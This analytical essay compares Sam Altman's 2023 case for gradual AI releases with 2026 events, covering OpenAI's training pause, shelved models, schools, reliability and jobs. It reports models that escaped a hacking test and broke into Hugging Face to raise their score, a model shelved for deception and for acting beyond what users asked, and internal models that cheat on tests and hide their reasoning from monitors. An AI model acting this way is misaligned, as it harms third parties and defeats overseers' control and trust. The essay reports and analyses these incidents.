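In July 2026 an agent running on OpenAI models did roughly what Altman had said it would be unwise to allow. OpenAI was testing how well the models could exploit vulnerable software. The models escaped the test environment, reached the open internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, where they obtained information that raised their score. Hugging Face reported the attack to the police before it knew the source. It announced the breach on 16 July, and five days later OpenAI disclosed that its own models were responsible. According to Booth, the immediate consequences were limited.

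Specialists disagreed about how to describe the Hugging Face hack. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, called it a wake-up call about losing control of powerful systems. Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, said in Stokel-Walker (2026), *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*, "It's not gone rogue." He thought the agent had cheated to do what its makers asked. Woodward is probably right that nothing like rebellion took place, but the danger Altman described in 2023 didn't require it. An agent that is good at breaking into computers is dangerous if it pursues even an ordinary goal by means nobody authorised.

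OpenAI had called the test environment "highly isolated". Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI contractor, pointed out that the environment had never been fully sealed, because the models could connect to a service for downloading software. An OpenAI employee told Booth anonymously that related incidents had been happening at the company for a while, and that OpenAI did not monitor models by default during evaluations.

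In 2023 Altman had treated the danger mainly as a question of what to release. In this case OpenAI had not released anything. The harm began during a capability test it was running, of the kind Altman had wanted regulators to rely on, so a rule triggered by the results would have come too late to prevent it.

AI companies had also created some of the danger themselves by deliberately training their models in cybersecurity. Altman partly conceded this in October 2026, when John Collison asked him on Cheeky Pint whether that training had been a mistake. He thought the public had a point in wondering "who asked for this?", and he said his field had not explained well why the benefits of AI were worth the potential downside.

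### Brakes

OpenAI deactivated one of the models involved, which it had never released or named, according to Fortune (2026). On 18 August it announced that it had paused some of its frontier training for two weeks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gave two reasons: the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that the company's next model, Astra, might be capable enough at hacking to cross the "critical" threshold in its safety policy. OpenAI used the pause to isolate its training systems better and extend its monitoring. It held back some larger runs for longer and restarted the large one on 28 August, after setting stricter security requirements.

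刘 (2026), in *急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, says OpenAI wanted its new monitors to raise an alarm within 30 minutes of suspicious activity, and estimated that they would add about 20 percent to the computing cost of the model activity they watched. Investors were already unhappy. OpenAI's revenue had grown 18 percent in the second quarter, to $6.7 billion, but its operating loss had reached $12.3 billion and Anthropic had overtaken it in sales. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that Anthropic had insisted days before that its safeguards were good enough for it to continue without slowing down. On this occasion OpenAI was the more cautious of the two in public.

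刘 notes that some online commentators were unconvinced. They pointed out that outsiders can't tell a pause for safety from a training run that has gone badly. The pause had little effect on the product schedule. Altman said at the time that a new model was still coming soon and that only later releases would slip. GPT-6 Astra went on sale sixteen days after the announcement. It was the first model OpenAI had planned to release that met the critical threshold, meaning it could find and exploit unknown security flaws by itself, so OpenAI restricted access to it.

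In 2026 Altman set out a much stricter principle than he had in 2023. He said OpenAI should neither train nor deploy a model unless it could make a credible case that people could control and monitor the model and that it was aligned with their intentions, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026). He wanted AI companies to adopt common standards, and the United States and China to cooperate on safety rules even as they competed. He and Dario Amodei of Anthropic also joined other industry leaders in calling for slower development, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). The 2026 principle requires a developer to stop until it can show that there is no danger or that the danger is under control, whereas the middle position Altman described to Roose and Newton in 2023 lets a developer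 go ahead until a danger appears.

OpenAI faced a test of the principle within two weeks. On 28 September it confirmed a Wall Street Journal report that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026), a Reuters story carried by CNA, reports that the company had planned to put the model into ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception. Ray's *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026) reports that the model also went beyond what users had asked without checking back for instructions.

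This is better evidence than the August pause that OpenAI can hold itself back, because it gave up a finished product with a launch date when it badly needed the revenue. It is also a little alarming, because only weeks earlier OpenAI had described GPT-6 Astra as better aligned than the model before it and better at staying within its authorised scope. Either the next version got worse in that respect or OpenAI had since raised its standard, and its published explanation doesn't make clear which.

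OpenAI designed the tests, set the bar and decided that the model had missed it. It would also have made the decision if the model had passed, so the public must trust the company's leaders to report a failure even when doing so would hurt the company. Musk's lawyers spent part of the spring trying to show that Altman could not be trusted in this way, and according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*, neither side came out of the trial with a reassuring story about who should govern AI. The company did report a failure in September, and it released the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

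## How did Altman expect society to change, and what has happened since?

Altman argued for releasing AI in steps because researchers can't find out in a laboratory how society will respond to it. Before a release, they can measure how well a model writes code or how often it gives dangerous instructions, but how teachers will change homework and what people will come to rely on depend on millions of people reacting to the model and to one another. Altman told Roose and Newton that society and the technology therefore have to develop together. If a company releases each system early, schools, courts and employers meet it while it is still weak and have time to adjust before a stronger one arrives. He said the alternative, in which a small group builds AGI in secret and switches it on all at once, would be "super bad".

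For the argument to hold, a mistake at any step must also be small enough to tolerate, and people must adjust about as fast as new models appear. Otherwise, a series of releases only spreads the shock over time.

### Why OpenAI released ChatGPT when it did

Altman's main example was ChatGPT, which OpenAI launched with GPT-3.5 although it already had the stronger GPT-4. He said OpenAI did this so that society would not encounter the chat interface and GPT-4 at the same time. The dates are consistent with his explanation, since OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, launched ChatGPT on 30 November and released GPT-4 the following March.

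*Inside the Chaos at OpenAI* (2023), by Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel in The Atlantic, gave a less flattering account. It drew on interviews with ten current and former employees, according to Tech Policy Press' *The Saga at OpenAI*. In the autumn of 2022, a rumour went round OpenAI that Anthropic was building a chatbot. In November, OpenAI's leaders told staff to launch one within weeks by putting a chat interface on GPT-3.5, which they already had. Some employees thought this was rushed.

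Other evidence suggests haste. On his weblog the programmer Simon Willison quotes a Forbes report that Altman and his colleagues had shelved the chatbot that autumn to work on more specialised products, and revived it in November after those failed to catch on inside the company. Shelving the chatbot fits poorly with any plan to get the public used to chat before GPT-4 arrived. Willison also reproduces an email that Altman sent the board on 1 October 2022, which became public through *Musk v. Altman*. In it Altman proposed releasing a different model that people could run on their own computers, "before Stability or someone else does". He thought this would discourage others from releasing similar models and make it harder for new efforts to get funding.

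Both accounts of ChatGPT's launch can be true, because fear of Anthropic explains why OpenAI launched in November, and Altman's reason explains why its leaders were content to use the weaker model. Altman did not invent his reason afterwards, since Hao and Warzel report that executives were already saying the launch would show them how people used AI, and that it suited the company's policy of gradual release. An article for ChatGPT's third anniversary, excerpted in Briefly's *The World Still Hasn't Made Sense of ChatGPT*, also credits Altman with both motives.

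The launch was consistent with Altman's policy, but it doesn't show that the policy guided the decision. GPT-4 was not ready in November 2022, so a company that cared only about beating Anthropic would have released the same model on the same day.

OpenAI also didn't think it was introducing society to anything. According to The Atlantic's report, quoted in Willison (2023), employees bet on how many people would try ChatGPT in its first week, and the highest guess was 100,000. It had a million users within five days. Many staff, including some who worked on safety, didn't know it had launched, and neither did the board, if Toner is right. This weakens the claim that OpenAI planned a careful introduction, but it is fairly good evidence for the premise that a laboratory can't foresee how people will respond.

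The head start was also too short for most institutions to rewrite a policy. OpenAI released GPT-4 three and a half months after ChatGPT, and Microsoft's Bing chatbot was already running on it in February 2023, about ten weeks after ChatGPT appeared.

### Schools

Altman gave education as his example of successful adjustment, saying that schools had banned ChatGPT and then embraced it. That was a fair description of New York City, which blocked ChatGPT on school devices and networks in January 2023 and lifted the ban in May.

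In September 2026 New York and Los Angeles, the two largest school districts in the United States, announced new bans on student use of generative AI. Education Week's *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything. Can School Districts Really Ban It?* (2026) reports that New York's ban covers elementary and middle schools and that Los Angeles's is a moratorium for all students.

In early 2023 officials were reacting to a product that was a few weeks old. By 2026 it had been available for almost four years, and researchers had found a reason to worry. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2025), Hamsa Bastani and colleagues tested GPT-4 as an aid for mathematics practice with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey. Students with an ordinary chatbot did 48 percent better on the practice problems than students without one, but 17 percent worse when both groups then took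 an exam without it. A version that gave teacher-designed hints instead of answers largely removed the harm. A ban is therefore a blunt remedy, since much depends on the tool's design, but it has some basis in evidence.

Altman told *Hard Fork* that schools were alarmed by the technology at first but then accepted it, which is no longer true in the two largest districts. One could still say that the new bans support him, because schools tried the technology, learned something and changed their rules. He wanted early release to make that possible. But if a ban and an embrace both count as adjustment, no school's behaviour could be evidence against him.

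### The reliability forecast

Altman expected people to stop discussing how unreliable AI models are by perhaps 2026, 2028 or 2030. They are still discussing it near the end of 2026.

One reason is that none of the six models in Epoch AI's tests of office work did any task to the standard Epoch expects of its staff. A high average score would not be enough either, because users also need to tell the good answers from the bad. Suppose a model answers 95 of 100 questions correctly and gets the other five wrong with equal confidence. Anyone with something at stake has to check all 100. If the model declined to answer those five, the user could rely on the rest, even though the model would know no more than before. Altman could still be right about his two later dates, but making models more knowledgeable may not be enough to meet them.

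### Abundance, jobs and inertia

Altman told the hosts that AGI would matter less than people think, because societies have a lot of inertia and people adapt quickly to what once astonished them. He expected material abundance and very different jobs, but expected governments to carry on.

He developed this picture in *The Gentle Singularity*, a June 2025 essay. "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started," he wrote, but people in the 2030s would still love their families and swim in lakes. Whole classes of jobs would disappear, but the world would grow rich so quickly that it could consider policies it had never been able to afford. He also expected systems capable of novel insights in 2026, and AI results in mathematics that year have confirmed his prediction. In September 2025, in *Abundant Intelligence*, Altman suggested that people might eventually consider access to AI "a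 fundamental human right".

By August 2026, Altman was explaining why so little had changed. In a conversation with the podcaster David Senra, quoted in Windows Central's *OpenAI's Sam Altman just admitted he was "wrong" about AI*, he said he had expected much more disruption very soon after GPT-4, with the software business "up for grabs right away". He said he had been wrong because "the economy just has so much inertia", and people kept buying from the same companies and using their tools in the same way. He was grateful for this inertia because it would make the transition "smoother and slower", but concluded that "we've all been too ambitious on timelines", according to TechSpot's *We've all been too ambitious* (2026).

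This confession is slightly strange, because he had predicted inertia to Roose and Newton only eight months after GPT-4 came out. Perhaps he had already learned the lesson by then, or perhaps he believed in inertia generally but forgot it when he estimated dates. Either way, he deserves more credit for the 2023 forecast than he gave himself.

Altman gave his own habits as an example, telling Senra that he had used a computer in much the same way for 20 years and still copied and pasted by hand, although OpenAI's coding agent Codex could have done such chores for him, according to Huxiu's *奥特曼最新采访* (2026). He blamed the product, saying that the technical parts all existed but nobody had yet combined them into something that changed how people use computers, as the iPhone had.

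People have taken up chatbots quickly, though more slowly than OpenAI hoped. TechSpot cites a survey in which 49 percent of American adults used AI chatbots, up from 33 percent two years earlier. The Information reported in July 2026 that ChatGPT was close to a billion weekly users, a milestone OpenAI had hoped to reach seven months earlier. But people and their employers have been slow to change how they work.

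Abundance would have to come from people using AI, and so far OpenAI is spending far more to supply AI than customers pay for it. Windows Central reported that the company was looking to spend $50 billion on computing power in 2026, on revenue of roughly $25 billion.

Inertia is one explanation for the slow change at work, and it suits anyone selling AI because it attributes the delay to the customers. Another is that AI is unreliable. An employer who has to check everything a model writes may save little time, however open-minded the staff are. The rapid change in programming suggests that unreliability accounts for a good part of the delay. Programmers have habits like anyone else, but they can often test a program by running it, and they have changed how they work quickly. In his October interview with Cheeky Pint, Altman recalled an outage of Codex at OpenAI. John Collison joked that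 everyone had forgotten how to code. "Not all the way," Altman replied, but he said the outage had made people wonder what would happen if they couldn't.

The best evidence on jobs also casts some doubt on the idea that inertia makes change gentle. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, used payroll records covering millions of American workers to compare occupations highly exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service, with less exposed ones. After allowing for shocks that hit a whole firm at once, it found that employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations had fallen 13 percent relative to the least exposed since late 2022. Older workers in the same occupations kept their jobs. Higher interest rates and the after-effects of the pandemic hiring boom may explain some of the fall, though the paper still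 found it after excluding technology firms. The data end in mid-2025, before the much stronger agents of 2026.

If they are right, inertia protected people who already had jobs. Employers who are reluctant to dismiss anyone can stop hiring instead, so a transition that is smooth for current workers can hurt people who have not started work yet.

Altman has also become less satisfied with abundance as a promise. He told Senra that many people value autonomy and a say in their future more than a universal basic income. He called it an "anti-human" sales pitch to offer people safety and abundance in exchange for letting a few companies control AI, and said he hoped instead for a boom in small businesses. In 2023 he had expected governments to continue, and they have, but it was harder to say whether they or the AI companies would hold the power.

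People's slowness to change their habits also gives them no protection from dangers that don't depend on adoption. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems, and this didn't require Hugging Face to change how it worked. Slowness to change can also make such dangers worse by delaying the defence. On Cheeky Pint, Altman explained why serious flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs a large share of the world's websites, had gone unnoticed for so long. He said people had known for some time that models were becoming good at finding security flaws, but hardly anyone had used them to search the enormous amount of code already on the internet.

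### Models that OpenAI may never release

Iterative deployment depends on a company eventually releasing what it builds. Altman still defended the approach in August 2026. According to Huxiu's account of the Senra conversation, he said that OpenAI puts each generation of models in front of hundreds of millions of users as soon as it can, and learns from the failures they find. He did not think researchers could make AI safe by cutting themselves off from reality. He added that the doomsday some people predicted had not happened, and that they should revise their predictions.

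The absence of a catastrophe is good evidence about the safety of the models OpenAI has released, but weaker evidence about the next one, especially if that model is much more capable. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported for Axios in November that Anthropic and OpenAI both had models far more powerful than any they had released, and that many employees no longer believed these could be released safely. Mills drew on more than two dozen sources, who told her that the models had been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted to stop training new models altogether. Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

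AI companies have kept models private before. OpenAI held GPT-4 back for seven months, though it always meant to release it. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed "Model 2", which its staff used "heavily" for coding, agentic work and generating data but which the company said it had no plans to release, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic described it as one of many exploratory versions, and it was only modestly better than the company's other models, so it was not alarming by itself. But a policy of keeping the strongest models internal would come close to what Altman called "super bad", with a small group running systems that nobody else had been able to get used to.

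It would not be quite the same, because the existence of these models is public, more than one company has them, and outsiders see some of the results. Mills notes that an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude for the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and that unreleased models carried out the Hugging Face attack. People can prepare for a capability they have only heard about, for instance by fixing their software. But Altman's original point was that nobody can predict how society will respond to a system until people have it, and announcing the system doesn't change that.

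The argument for holding the models back is that a company can learn from a failure only if the failure is small, and Mills describes two reasons to doubt that it would be. First, developers train models by rewarding them for passing tests, and more capable models are better at finding ways to cheat. Second, researchers have relied on reading a model's written reasoning to catch dangerous plans, but her anonymous sources say that the most advanced internal models sometimes conceal their reasoning or write a misleading version of it. Some of these sources may want to win an argument inside their companies. But if they are right, neither company can be sure from its own tests what it would be releasing.

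Keeping a model inside the company also has dangers. The model may work on the company's code and help build its successors, and Altman discussed on the Cheeky Pint podcast why no one has yet solved the problem of confining a superhuman model to a sealed environment. Keeping models internal would also leave the most powerful AI with a few companies, an arrangement he had called anti-human.

OpenAI has tried a compromise. It released GPT-6 Astra widely but at first limited the strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). This gives defenders a chance to repair their systems before attackers have the same tool. But OpenAI learns less about how the public will respond, because vetted security specialists are not much like the public.

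In their replies to Mills, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic disputed that the gap exists. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility begins in training. The spokesperson added that Anthropic might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt its own interests. Anthropic had already delayed the initial training of a recent model to improve security.

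Altman publicly praised a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist for industry-wide limits on AI development, calling it the most important thing the company had published in a while. In 2023 he had relied on the timing of releases so that society could keep up. Limits on development would apply before release, while a company is still deciding what to build.
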